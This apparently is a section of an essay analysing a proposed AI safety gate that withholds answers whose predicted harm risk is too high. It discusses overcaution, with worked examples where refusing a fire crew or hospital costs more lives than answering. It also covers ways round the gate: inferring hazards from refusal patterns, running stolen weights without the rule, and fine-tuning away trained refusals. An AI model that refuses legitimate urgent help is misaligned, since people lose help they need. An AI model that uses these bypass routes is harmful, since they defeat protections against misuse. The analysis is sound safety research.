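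A gate could follow the same principle by refusing any question that has a plausible hazardous answer. Suppose users ask about 100 genetic changes to virus V, of which 10 would let it spread between people. The present rule might withhold only those 10 answers, so users could tell from the refusals which changes are dangerous. The stricter gate would withhold all 100, including the 90 that would tell vaccine researchers which changes they could ignore. It would still allow questions with no plausible hazardous answer, such as how to store a common vaccine.

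A less obvious drawback is that the gate could no longer use all of the predictor's information. If the predictor has good evidence that change M works, it will rate even a vague answer of 0.5 as riskier than it would if M failed. A refusal based on that rating would still reveal something about whether M works. To reveal nothing, a refusal has to be based only on what the user could already know, such as a published list of forbidden topics.

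That would sacrifice too many useful answers on most questions. Refusals usually reveal less than in Ana's case, because the user may not know the cutoff, or whether the answer or something else in the context triggered the refusal. The system-level limit also accounts for the leak. A system that withholds everything reveals nothing by refusing, so any harm from informative refusals counts towards A_safe. The per-answer rule handles the leak less well, since it may release an answer because a refusal would reveal nearly as much. A reasonable compromise would be to refuse by topic in a few areas where a single confirmed fact could do great damage, and to use the ordinary rule elsewhere.

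### When silence does harm

The assumption that silence is safe, which Bengio and colleagues state in Remark 5.10, often fails in emergencies, and the resulting harm can be large. Suppose a fire crew asks whether spraying water on a burning chemical will release a poisonous gas, and the designers have chosen a poison gas attack as the harm event. The predictor estimates that answering would double the chance of an attack, from one in a million to two in a million. This raises the natural log of the probability by 0.69, so a gate with a cutoff of 0.5 withholds the answer.

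Having the answer lowers the crew's chance of using water, which would kill 20 people, from 30% to 2%. Withholding the answer therefore adds 5.6 expected deaths. Even if an attack would kill 10,000 people, releasing the answer adds only 0.01. The gate still withholds it, which adds 560 times as many expected deaths as releasing it, although every estimate is accurate.

Adding deaths in the fire as a separate harm event would not help, because the rule does not count a reduced risk in an answer's favor. Joining the two events with "or" would make the gate release the answer, but could hide a real increase in the rarer harm. To handle both harms, designers have to decide how many deaths in fires they would accept to prevent an attack. The gate would then choose by expected value, though still between only two options.

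Designers can avoid some of these cases more simply. The policy layer could add a note to the context that the question came over a fire service's verified line. If the note lowered the estimated chance of an attack after release to 1.1 in a million, the rise would be 0.10 and the system would answer. A refusal can also trigger a fallback, such as a call to a chemist on duty, which works if the chemist replies before the crew has to act.

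Refusing to answer becomes more dangerous as people come to rely on the system. Suppose 1% of a hospital's poisoned patients die under a specialist's care. The hospital buys the system and lets the specialist go. Now 2% die, and 5% would die if the system refused every question. If the harm event is a patient's death, both the per-answer rule and the system-level limit can show no added risk, because they compare answering with refusing. The death rate has still doubled since the hospital bought the system. Designers would need to separately compare the current death rate with the rate before the purchase, especially since a system that never answers gets a perfect score under A_safe.

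### Running the predictor without the gate

Anyone with a copy of the predictor's weights can call it directly and skip the release rule. Bengio and colleagues put deliberate misuse of an honest predictor outside the scope of their argument. The best practical defense is to keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access to the complete system. This keeps the release rule in place until someone steals or publishes the weights.

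Refusals trained into the weights are not much harder to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that at most several hundred steps of further training can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, quickly lost its effect when they continued training on ordinary encyclopedia text. A company that trained such a model further on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

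A more durable approach is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words, of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards, though the researchers caution that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms.

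Filtering whole documents can miss short passages. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

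On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest of these models is still very small for a predictor meant to reason about the whole world. A stronger predictor might work out some of the missing facts from the science that remains.

### A predictor that knows too little to judge

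Filtering removes knowledge that the gate needs. This is often a minor problem for the predictor's own answers. If the predictor never learned much about virus V, its estimate for change M will be poorly informed and of little use to a terrorist, so the gate has less to withhold.

The conflict is more serious when the hazardous knowledge comes from outside the predictor. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use such knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. If a user attaches a research article to a question, a filtered predictor might answer accurately but lack the background to foresee what someone could do with the answer. It would have the same difficulty screening another AI that had learned the filtered material.

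The evidence on how much judgment survives filtering is mixed. Some earlier studies found that removing toxic text from training made it harder to teach models to respond safely to toxic requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model may need to understand toxic behaviour to avoid it, but that the same isn't true of precise scientific knowledge. Rathi and Radford's results partly support this. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model, so they could still recognize the subject. However, the token-filtered models struggled with distinctions within medicine, and models trained on filtered documents refused too often.

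A gate can enforce a ban on questions about virus V just by recognizing the subject. To apply the release rule, it must judge how much a particular answer would raise the odds of an epidemic. Filtering therefore suits a gate that refuses by topic better than one that estimates the harm from each answer.

Filtering the training data also fits poorly with the theory behind the predictor. Bengio and colleagues want the dataset to serve only as evidence about what is true, but a developer who removes papers because of how readers might use them is choosing data for its consequences. The filtered predictor could still match the correct posterior for its reduced dataset, but it would identify fewer hazards, so the same omission could make both the gate and the safety analysis miss one.

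O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a restricted database and give its model access only when serving trusted users. A policy layer could adapt this idea by adding the restricted records to the two harm queries but not to the query that produces the answer, so the predictor would use the hazardous knowledge only to judge the answer. Someone who stole only the weights would not get the restricted records.

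Bengio and colleagues do not propose this arrangement, and it has its own weaknesses. It requires the predictor to use records in its context nearly as well as knowledge from training, which O'Brien and colleagues tested only with multiple-choice questions. Refusals would also depend on the restricted records, so a patient user might learn some of their contents by tracking which requests are refused.
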